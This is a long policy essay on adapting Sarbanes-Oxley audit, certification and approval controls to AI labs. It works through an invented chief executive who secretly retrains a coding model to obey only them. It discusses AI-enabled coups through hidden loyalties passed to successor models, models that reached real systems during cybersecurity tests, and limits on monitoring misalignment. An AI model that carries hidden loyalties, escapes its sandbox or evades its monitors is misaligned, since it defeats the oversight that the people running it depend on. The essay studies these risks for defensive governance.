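Suppose the chief executive of the invented lab wants to retrain its best coding model to secretly obey the chief executive, even against the company's instructions. The retraining needs 2 × 10^23 operations, or about seven hours on 20,000 chips. The chief executive tells the head of computing to bypass the scheduler's approval check and start the run, calling it a confidential project.

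Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act puts an audit committee of independent directors in charge of hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. Members can't accept consulting or other fees from the company beyond their directors' fees. They can hire their own lawyers at the company's expense. Without these rules, a finance chief could replace an auditor who asked awkward questions. Beasley and colleagues found that 26% of the fraud companies had changed auditors between their last clean accounts and their last fraudulent ones, compared with 12% of similar companies without fraud. Some of those auditors may have left by choice.

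At the lab, a similar committee, such as the one the White House Accord calls for, should appoint the outside evaluator. Dismissing the head of safety or cutting their pay should also require the committee's consent, so that the head of safety could refuse the secret run without risking their job. But the committee can act only on what it knows, so the scheduler should automatically alert a committee member whenever anyone bypasses the approval check.

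**Certification.** The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company personally certify its reports and can go to prison for doing so falsely. Madden (2026), a private individual writing to the SEC, recalls that before 2002 executives could delegate compliance and plead "plausible deniability". If a lab's chief executive had to certify each quarter that every run had its approvals, they would have to disclose a secret run or lie in writing. But certification wouldn't stop the run, and might come three months after it.

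**Complaint channels.** The audit committee must also set up a way for employees to report accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. Section 806 forbids listed companies to punish employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee fired for reporting can seek reinstatement and back pay. Section 1107 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence.

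Section 806 might not protect an engineer who reports the secret run, because an unsafe run isn't necessarily a fraud on shareholders. California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. That may not include the engineer whom the head of computing tells to start the run. The lab should extend the same protection to everyone by contract.

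The complaint must also reach someone the chief executive doesn't control. Anthropic requires complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to go to a board member, but it has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive. A seven-hour run would also end long before the board's next quarterly update.

Each quarter, listed companies must disclose any change that has materially affected their internal control over financial reporting, or is reasonably likely to. If the lab's chief executive exempted "confidential projects" from the second approval, a similar rule would make the lab report the exemption. Quarterly reporting is too slow for this, so the lab should tell the independent directors within a day, and the exemption shouldn't take effect until they agree.

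Paragraph .14 of the PCAOB's AS 2201 requires auditors to evaluate a company's controls against management override. It lists five kinds of controls that might help, each of which has a rough counterpart at an AI lab.

| Controls in the accounts over | What a lab's auditor could look at |
|---|---|
| Large or unusual transactions, especially late entries | Runs outside the normal queue, or started on an executive's word |
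| Adjustments at the end of a period | Changes to a model after its final tests and before release |
| Deals with related parties | Computing time or model access for another company that an executive owns |
| Important management estimates | Risk forecasts that an executive wrote or revised |
| Pressure on managers to falsify results | Bonuses that depend on a launch date |

Paragraph .24 adds that override may need particular attention at smaller companies, where senior managers perform more of the controls themselves, and that closer oversight by the audit committee may help. A lab with thousands of employees can have the same problem if only a handful of them understand its most advanced training runs.

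Most of these measures punish or expose an executive afterwards, so the lab also needs controls that can stop its own chief executive before they act. If loading the weights of its strongest models takes two approvals, one of the approvers should report to the independent directors. Starting a job without the scheduler should require two administrators from different teams. The chief executive would then have to persuade several people, at least one of whom they couldn't dismiss.

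### When no staff have to agree

Sullivan needed the acquiescence of many employees, and some of them balked. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what happens when a leader no longer needs people. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and they describe three ways it might happen:

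- A political or military leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- The head of an AI project builds secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army had deployed them.
- A few senior people keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design to gain power.

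The secret loyalty is the hardest of these for an approval process to handle. At today's labs, an executive probably needs several researchers to train one into a model and keep quiet about it. If AI agents prepare the data, start the training run and write the test report, the executive may not need anyone else. A model with a secret loyalty could also help train its successor and pass the loyalty on, so one unapproved run could affect every later model.

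Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. Approval rules must therefore apply to everyone, regardless of rank. An agent should refuse to start a run without valid approvals even if the chief executive orders it to, and the chief executive shouldn't be able to edit the agent's instruction to refuse. People outside the project should be able to inspect the training data, since a well-designed secret loyalty might not show up in tests. The lab should also log executives' use of its strongest models, especially versions without safeguards.

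No lab leader is known to have attempted this, and a coup needs far more than a loyal coding model. But these controls would also stop much less dramatic abuses, such as an executive having a model recommend products from their other companies. The burden is modest because the controls apply to few runs and people.

Sharing access is harder to justify. It keeps a small group, such as the lab's leaders, from having exclusive use of the weights, but giving the weights to more people increases the risk of theft. A lab could limit the weights to a few people while letting many more see the training records and several outside parties use the finished model.

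Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It recommends that, once AI can automate most AI research, developers restrict the ability of all insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on internal use. But it says it can't commit unconditionally to following such industry-wide recommendations alone.

### Boards that answer to the chief executive

All of this depends on independent directors, and executives can weaken them in several ways. WorldCom's directors were nominally outsiders, and the board seemed to meet many of the standard checklists of the time. But nearly all had come from companies that Ebbers had bought, and he controlled their agenda. Beginning in September 2000, they approved company loans and guarantees for him that grew to more than $400 million. Beasley and colleagues found relatively few differences between the boards of companies with and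 without fraud, and some were the opposite of what one might expect. A lab therefore learns little from counting its independent directors. It should also ask who proposed each director, whether they understand how the lab trains models, and how often they have refused a request.

Founders can keep control through shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder with 10% of the shares has about 53% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through such shares. When one person or group has more than half the votes, US stock exchanges don't require most of the directors to be independent. They still require an independent audit committee, but the founder can vote its members off the board at the next election. A founder-controlled lab could adopt rules that give committee members fixed terms and require the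 lab to disclose immediately when one leaves early, along with that member's own account of why.

Anthropic tried another solution, a Long-Term Benefit Trust designed to choose a growing share of the directors, and eventually a majority, so that neither executives nor investors would control the board. But directors also need practical power. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but couldn't make the dismissal last against the staff and the company's backers. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he had agreed to return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Smaller powers may be more usable, because a committee can refuse one training run much more easily than it can remove a popular chief executive.

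Pressure can also come from a government. Officials might ask a lab to remove a safeguard or train a secret model for national security reasons, and tell the chief executive not to inform the board. US securities law has a useful precedent. Under the Securities Exchange Act, a company that cooperates with a national security agency can be excused from its duties to keep accurate books and accounting controls, but only on these terms:

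- The head of the agency issues a specific written directive under the president's authority.
- The directive sets out the facts that justify it.
- It expires after a year unless the agency renews it in writing.
- The agency keeps a file and sends a summary to the intelligence committees in Congress every year.

A lab could insist on similar terms, so that a phone call from an official would never be enough. At least one approver and one independent director would need security clearances; otherwise, the chief executive would be the only person able to read the order. This would make it harder for an official to pass off a personal request as a state secret, though it would help little against a government that ignored the law.

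### Who may change the rules

An executive who can't get around an approval rule can try to repeal it. The best-documented case at a lab is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic made the change openly, which makes it easier to ask how such decisions should be made.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old text, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such cases. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment.

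Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

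Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones. If it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. In April it added that it might also pause in other cases.

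Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments could be trusted, because they saw no reason to expect other labs to keep such a promise if Anthropic couldn't.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one company might achieve little. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. The old commitment was valuable because it would bind the company when competition gave it a strong reason not to pause. Dropping it beforehand was more honest than breaking it during a training run, but outsiders never saw whether the company would have kept it.

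Anthropic's procedure for changing the policy separates some duties. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trustees. The company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect and logs the differences. However, the same two people who propose changes also approve Risk Reports under the policy, the trustees can't veto a change, and the public may get no advance notice.

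Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from its security standard on 14 May 2025, and on 22 May it announced that the standard applied to a new model. Its stated reasons were that misuse by large numbers of users was more likely to come from tricking the model than from stealing it, and that few employees could steal it. These reasons may be right, but a company that relaxes a rule eight days before applying it will find it hard to show that it didn't do so because the rule had become inconvenient.

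Financial reporting has two useful precedents. Enron's board set aside the company's code of conduct so that its finance chief could run the partnerships that hid its debts. Congress responded with section 406 of the Act, which makes listed companies promptly disclose any change to or waiver of their ethics code for senior financial officers, and the SEC gives them four business days to do so. The second precedent is that a listed company that chooses to change an accounting method must explain why the new one is preferable, get a letter from its auditor agreeing, and normally recalculate earlier years' figures so that investors can compare them.

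A lab could treat changes to its approval rules in a similar way:

| Proposed change | Who approves it | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter rule | The executive in charge of the policy | Effective at once, and published within a week |
| Clearer wording | The same executive, once the head of safety confirms that no past decision would change | Published beside the old wording |
| A looser rule | The independent directors, after written opinions from the safety team and the outside auditor | Published 30 days ahead, and not valid for runs already under review |
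| A waiver for one run | The independent directors | Published within four business days, with any sensitive details removed |

Before voting on a looser rule, the directors should see how it would have changed the previous year's decisions, which at the invented lab covered 60 high-risk changes and 4 frontier-scale runs. If the new rule would have let through five requests that the approvers refused or restricted, the directors can review those five and decide whether they would have been happy with the result.

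Making rules hard to loosen discourages a lab from adopting strict ones, and some strict rules turn out to be mistakes. A lab that is unsure about a rule could adopt it for a year and publish the expiry date at the start, when the rule would come up for review. The 30 days' notice could also cost the lab money if a competitor is ahead, but the notice period is meant to help the lab resist that kind of pressure.

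### A signature for AI

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a February 2026 preprint, proposes a law for AI companies modelled on the Act, with personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It argues that AI companies now report on their own capabilities, safety tests and readiness for deployment without outside verification or personal liability for misrepresentation. The proposed law would also stop companies from deflecting blame by treating an AI as a legal person. That would help deter executives from overriding controls, because an executive who could blame the model would have little reason to fear signing a certification.

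The comparison with accounting is weaker when it comes to what the executive would sign. Accountants have detailed standards for deciding whether revenue is correct, but nobody has an equivalent for whether a model is safe. If officers had to certify safety itself, careful ones might refuse to sign for anything, while others would sign a statement so full of qualifications that it meant nothing. A statement about the procedure would be easier to check. The chief executive could certify that, to their knowledge:

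- every run and release that needed two approvals had them before it started, except those on an attached list
- nobody, including the chief executive, had a model changed outside the approval record
- the lab has disclosed every waiver and every looser rule
- the independent directors and the auditor know of any attempt to bypass the controls

An investigator could compare most of these with the scheduler's log. The first two would directly cover the secret run in the example. They wouldn't cover a reckless run that both approvers had properly signed, so the lab still needs competent approvers and outside review.

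Officers would also need a sound basis for signing. Corporate Compliance Insights' *When AI writes numbers who has reasonable basis certify it* distinguishes AI that helps a person decide from AI whose output becomes part of the record the officer certifies. At a lab, agents may write both the log and its summary. The chief executive should therefore get written statements from the people who run the scheduler and the safety tests, as many finance chiefs do from their divisions. Someone should also check a sample of the log by hand.

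Criminal penalties do not guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to face charges of false certification under the Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in its fraud. Ebbers never signed such a certificate, but he got 25 years in prison under older fraud laws.

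Certification would probably work best on executives who are tempted to cut corners and would rather not ask whether a run had the required approvals. It would do much less to deter someone planning the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, because that person would expect to control the prosecutors afterwards. But the chief executive relies on statements from subordinates. An engineer who has to sign for the scheduler's log every quarter has a personal reason to refuse a secret job, and a document to show the independent directors when explaining why.

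## Auditing whether the approvals happened

If a chief executive has to certify that every large run had its approvals before it started, somebody outside the approval process has to check. Financial auditors do this every year for changes to accounting software, and most of their method would work at a lab.

### Following one change through the system

An audit of change controls often begins with a walkthrough. The auditor follows one change from the first request to the live system, using the same documents and software as the staff. For the invoice job, the auditor would read the ticket, see how the developer gets into the separate copy of the system, compare the test results with the finance manager's approval, and find the installation in the live system's log.

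At each important step, the auditor asks the person responsible what the procedure requires. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, the questions should go beyond the single change being examined, because broader questions may reveal that a necessary control is missing. A good example is "What do you do when the finance manager is on holiday?"

At the invented lab, the auditor might choose the 43-day run in the model record. A researcher explains that nobody can swap a dataset after approval because the scheduler compares fingerprints, and the auditor asks to see the scheduler reject a swapped dataset. The auditor then asks a cluster engineer how people start jobs when the scheduler is down. The engineer describes a maintenance command that starts a job directly on the machines. Engineers use it for hardware tests, and nobody had thought of it as a way to train a model.

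The command is a failure of design effectiveness, since one engineer could still launch a large run alone even if staff followed every written step. If the command didn't exist but approvers had been signing two days after runs started, the design would be sound and the operating effectiveness poor. A walkthrough is usually enough to judge design, and it makes sense to do it first, because checking individual approvals achieves little if people can bypass the procedure.

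### What counts as proof

AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with examples for a lab.

| Test | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks approvers whether they review every high-risk run | People can be wrong, or lie |
| Observation | Watches the board discuss a run | People take more care when an auditor is in the room |
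| Inspection | Reads the change record, the logins and the times | A rubber-stamp approval can leave the same record as a careful one |
| Re-performance | Repeats a safety test on a saved copy of the model, or tries to start a harmless job with an expired approval | A control that works today may not have worked in March |

Auditors can't conclude from inquiry alone that a control works. They need more evidence for riskier controls, and they generally need more evidence to conclude that a control works than to conclude that it has failed.

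A staff survey is a form of inquiry. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used one as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and METR (2026) found that the survey showed little about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR knew from earlier research that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

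Automatic controls take less work to test because software should handle identical requests the same way. The auditor could submit four harmless jobs to the scheduler: one with a single approver, one with an altered dataset, one above its compute ceiling and one with an expired approval. If the scheduler rejects all four, the auditor mainly needs to find out who could have changed its code or settings during the year and whether anyone did.

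### Starting from the logs

An auditor can do all of this carefully and still miss every unauthorised change by working from the wrong list. Suppose the subscription company has 400 tickets for changes to its revenue program, but the live system's log shows 412 installations, 12 of them without a ticket. An auditor who samples 25 of the tickets will find 25 approvals. The result would be the same if there were 1,000 installations without tickets, because none of them would be on the list of tickets.

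The auditor should therefore draw the list of changes from the system where they took effect. Accountants call this a test of completeness. A random sample of 25 installations from the log has about a 53% chance of including at least one of the 12, whereas comparing the two full lists by computer would find all 12 in seconds. Sampling is better kept for questions that need judgement, such as whether the approver understood the test results.

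The log may be incomplete too. Auditors should extract the list themselves or watch someone do it, because a filter in the query can leave out a server that someone doesn't want audited. They should also find out who can edit the log and compare its totals with a record that other people keep.

At a lab, the scheduler's log would omit any job that an engineer started with the maintenance command. The chips' own usage records would show it, but only if they were compared with the log over short enough intervals. The chief executive's secret retraining run in the earlier example needed seven hours on 20,000 chips, or 140,000 chip-hours. If the lab has 50,000 chips, that is 0.4% of a month's capacity, too little to distinguish from repairs and idle time in a monthly total. An hourly comparison would show 40% of the chips busy for seven hours with no logged job.

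For releases, the auditor can take the fingerprint of every model answering requests and look for each one's approval. The check should include models that only staff use. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment, and this check would directly test whether each internal model went through that review.

Anthropic ran into a completeness problem in summer 2026, while looking for cases where its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests where they believed a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. An AI agent had done the search and missed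 a set of transcripts from tests that also had access. Staff found those in August while putting together transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search is much stronger evidence because it didn't depend on staff knowing which tests had been connected. But Claude was judging Claude's transcripts, so an outside auditor would want to read a sample, including some that the scan hadn't flagged.

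### How much a sample shows

Auditors often test around 25 examples of a control that operates every day. If a share *p* of all changes lack a valid approval, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 5% of changes are unapproved, an auditor who samples 25 has a 0.95^25, or about 28%, chance of finding no missing approvals.

The same formula gives the highest rate still plausible after a clean sample. For 25 changes and 90% confidence, it is 1 − 0.1^(1/25), or about 8.8%. The table applies this to the invented lab's 6,000 production changes a year.

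| Sample size, with no faults found | 90% upper bound on the unapproved share | Unapproved changes the year could still contain | Chance of picking one particular change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.8% | about 530 | 0.4% |
| 45 | 5.0% | about 300 | 0.8% |
| 60 | 3.8% | about 230 | 1.0% |
| 230 | 1.0% | about 60 | 3.8% |

Sampling can show that staff usually follow the procedure, which is what a financial auditor mostly needs to know. But as with the emergency changes, even a sample of 230 would probably miss a single change that an insider wanted to hide.

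If one of the 25 changes has no approval, the upper bound rises to about 15%. AS 2201 doesn't require a control to work every time, so the auditor has to find out what happened. An approver who agreed by phone and forgot to log in is a different problem from an engineer who used a colleague's password.

The lab makes only 60 high-risk changes a year, so the auditor should examine them all. If three had no approval, a sample of 25 would miss all three about 19% of the time. Sampling makes even less sense for the lab's 4 frontier-scale runs a year, because an auditor who checked two would have a 50% chance of missing a single unapproved run.

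Checking all four runs shows what happened that year but is weak evidence of how reliable the process is. A process that failed 44% of the time would still produce four clean runs about one year in ten. The auditor therefore needs to test the scheduler's lock directly and read the list of jobs it refused. If someone tried three times to start a run with one approver, the directors should hear about it even though the lock blocked every attempt.

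Staff shouldn't be able to predict the tests. Under AS 2201, auditors vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year. A lab's auditor could arrive unannounced in the week before a launch, when people have the strongest reason to skip a step.

A financial auditor's opinion on controls applies only to the last day of the company's financial year. If the company repairs a faulty control in September and the new version has run long enough to test, the auditor doesn't have to test the old one to give that opinion. This is reasonable for accounts because the auditor also checks the year's figures, and the company can correct them. A lab can't undo a theft of model weights in March, so its auditor should give an opinion on its controls for the whole year.

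### Grading a failure

Auditors grade faults in controls, in increasing order of severity, as deficiencies, significant deficiencies or material weaknesses. A deficiency exists when a control's design, or the way people operate it, doesn't let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time during their normal work. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough that the people who oversee the accounts should know about it.

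The severity of a control deficiency depends on how likely the company's controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be, even if none has occurred. A company that leaves its safe open for a month should get the same grade whether or not anything is stolen.

A lab could adapt the grades as follows:

| Grade | Proposed meaning at a lab | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control over runs or releases is missing or doesn't work, but other controls keep the possible harm small | The executive in charge, in writing |
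| Significant deficiency | The fault could let a high-risk change through without proper approval, but another control would probably catch it before serious harm | The independent directors as well |
| Material weakness | The fault leaves a reasonable possibility that one of the lab's listed material outcomes will happen, and no other control would stop it in time | The directors at once, and the public in the auditor's report |

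"In time" has to mean before the harm becomes permanent, which could be a day or two for an unapproved training run but may be minutes when someone is copying weights out of the company. The lab should probably also read "reasonable possibility" more strictly than accountants do, since a 1% chance of losing its strongest model's weights is worse than a 1% chance of restating its accounts.

Two invented failures show how the grades work. In the first, the ticketing software breaks for a month, and engineers restart training runs 40 times without recording the restarts. The scheduler keeps working and confirms each time that the code, data and settings are unchanged. The auditor finds 40 violations but grades the failure as a deficiency, because nobody could have used it to start a different run.

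In the second, a former employee's administrator account stays active for three weeks. Anyone with its password could have started a job of any size without approval and without triggering an alert. The logs show that nobody used it, so there were no violations, but this is a material weakness because one person could have launched a dangerous run alone. If the account could also edit the logs, the auditor couldn't be sure that nobody had used it.

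A compensating control could lower the second grade. If another team's system compared the chips' activity with the approved jobs every hour and could pause anything that didn't match, an unapproved run would last about an hour. If the auditor tested the hourly comparison and found that it worked, they might call the fault a significant deficiency. This system wouldn't help if the account could also copy weights.

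Faults can also be more serious in combination. Late approval records are a minor problem while the scheduler enforces the rules. But if the fingerprint check is also broken, a researcher could change the data after the run has started and get an approval that appears to cover the change. Under AS 2201, auditors consider faults together when they affect the same part of the accounts. A lab's auditor should do the same with faults that affect the same material outcome.

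A recent case would be a good test of the lab's grades. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safety classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It then raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though it still rated the risk "low" or below. Revising the assessment was right, even if nobody exploited the gap. The grade would depend on how much dangerous material could have got through and whether another safeguard would have stopped it. The eleven months would count against the lab, because they suggest that it wasn't regularly checking whether the classifiers covered everything they should.

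An auditor who finds a material weakness in a listed company's accounting controls must issue an adverse opinion, a public statement that the controls were not effective. At a lab, the directors could also suspend new high-risk runs until the lab fixes the weakness. Managers would then have a strong reason to argue for a lower severity grade, so the auditor should decide the grade and managers should only be able to add a written reply.

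### Auditors inside the lab

Large companies have internal auditors, who work for the company but report to the board's audit committee. Jonas Schuett's *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) argues that AI labs should have them too. Internal auditors could find weak risk controls, give the board a more accurate picture than it gets from managers, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett also warns that senior managers can capture the function, and that its value depends on the individual auditors' ability to recognise bad practice.

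Internal auditors have a big advantage over outsiders because they are at the lab all year. At the invented lab, they could match the scheduler's log with the approvals every week and examine all 60 high-risk changes and all 4 frontier-scale runs. At three hours each, the examinations would take 192 hours a year, or about five weeks of one person's time.

WorldCom's internal auditors reported mostly to the finance chief. A lab should avoid that mistake by letting its independent directors hire, pay and dismiss the head of internal audit.

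Labs already do some internal checking. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came with a review by two colleagues and an independent one by METR. This is closer to peer review than to internal audit, since the reviewers examined an argument about risk rather than whether staff had followed a procedure. Anthropic's August 2026 report also includes a review by Claude of the section on misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. Claude may well spot errors, but it isn't an independent reviewer of whether Claude can be trusted.

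### What METR could and could not see

METR has probably done more outside review of labs than anyone else, and its reviews show how much such work depends on access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

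The three reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. They drew no lists from Anthropic's systems and tested no controls. Examples found only in the internal version still led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

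Earlier reviews had similar limits. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In the auditors' ranking, these count as inspection and inquiry. METR also had its own tests of the model's capabilities, but those couldn't show whether Anthropic's staff had followed a procedure.

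Access improved while the October review was under way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still remove confidential information.

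METR published its first results under these terms on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A lab that mistakenly places a model below a threshold may apply the wrong approval procedure to every later decision about that model.

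Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers go faster. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to take METR's word.

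Financial auditors keep most of their working papers private, so Anthropic's redactions aren't unusual in themselves. But if a company restricts what they can examine, they can't give an opinion on its controls and must say so publicly or withdraw. A lab's auditor should follow the same rule. If the lab withholds the scheduler's log, saying so is more useful than giving a favourable opinion based on the tickets.

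An audit of approvals should also need fewer redactions than a review of capabilities. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the finding that "every frontier-scale run had two valid approvals before it started." The number and size of the runs might be sensitive, but the auditor could publish the number of violations and their grades without disclosing either.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, has a more basic objection to current plans for auditing labs. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial answer where developers state specific safety claims and outside evaluators try to verify or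 disprove them.

Cotra's objection is strong against a claim such as "this model isn't scheming" but, as with the chief executive's certificate, much weaker against a claim about approvals. Readers may mistake a clean report on approvals for evidence that the models are safe.

### Who checks the outside auditors

Six companies have promised under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors or evaluators by the end of 2026. Avani Desai, the head of the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope, for example, and customers might read the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

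Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules requiring accreditation, which is a reason to be careful about Desai's remedies. These include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review. The gap itself is easy to confirm from the Accord's text.

Financial auditors work under much tighter rules. The lead partner holds a state licence and must hand over to someone else after five years. The firm must register with the PCAOB, which inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids a firm from designing a client's accounting systems or running its internal audit while also auditing its accounts, because the firm would be checking its own work. None of this guarantees a good audit, but the PCAOB can fine a firm for a bad one or bar it from auditing listed companies.

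Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture would test such rules. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic, observe models during training and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic concedes that no standards exist for what the evaluators may see or how they should report it.

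Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a shared fund or from government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Listed companies pay their own auditors too, so direct payment alone doesn't show that an evaluator lacks independence. But at a listed company the audit committee hires the auditor and sets the fee. SEC rules also let a financial auditor buy a client's products as an ordinary customer, but forbid most closer business relationships. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. Accenture could meet those criteria only if losing Anthropic's goodwill wouldn't hurt it much, which an outsider can't easily judge.

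The most detailed plan for closing the gap comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine a company as a whole, including its internal deployments and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- At level 1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. It would be the starting point for all leading developers.
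- Level 2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs.
- Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

An audit of approvals could probably reach level 2 now, if the auditor draws the list of runs from the lab's own systems and tests the scheduler. Directors who suspected the chief executive would want level 4. A chief executive helped by the cluster administrators might falsify the scheduler's log and the chips' usage records together, and no routine audit would reliably find that.

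Brundage and colleagues also recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between a lab and a firm that audits it. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that do this kind of work, so they too have an interest in demand for it, although they are also proposing a body that would inspect and discipline them.

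The proposal that findings should expire is especially useful for approvals. A financial audit report stays on file unchanged for a year, but a lab's engineers might replace the scheduler a month after an auditor tests it. The report on the scheduler should therefore name the version tested and lapse automatically when the lab installs another.

No such body exists yet, so a lab hiring an auditor now has to put the protections in the contract. Besides leaving the appointment to the independent directors, the lab could set a term of three to five years to make it harder to replace the auditor after one bad report. The contract should give the auditor direct access to the logs, the right to publish the grade of every material weakness, and a duty to list anything it asked for and didn't get. It should also ban the auditor from selling the lab advice on the controls it tests.

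## What two decades of Sarbanes-Oxley show about results and costs

A lab can hire a good auditor under a good contract and still not know whether its approvals prevent any harm. Researchers have been able to study a similar question in company accounts, because larger listed companies have had their controls audited since 2004. They have compared the auditors' reports with errors that came to light later. The audits seem to make accounts somewhat more reliable, but their results are a poor guide to which companies will have to correct their figures.

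### How often the warning came first

A company restates its accounts when it corrects figures it has already published. If the error was material, the controls had failed to catch it, so researchers can check the original reports to see whether the company had disclosed a material weakness.

*How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examined companies that had restated their accounts and had weak controls at the time of the error. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong. The others had called their controls effective, and so had their auditors. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital, were large, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more work, or if the company had recently changed its auditor or managers.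 A leading AI lab is large and often needs to raise money, so it has similar reasons to prefer a clean report.

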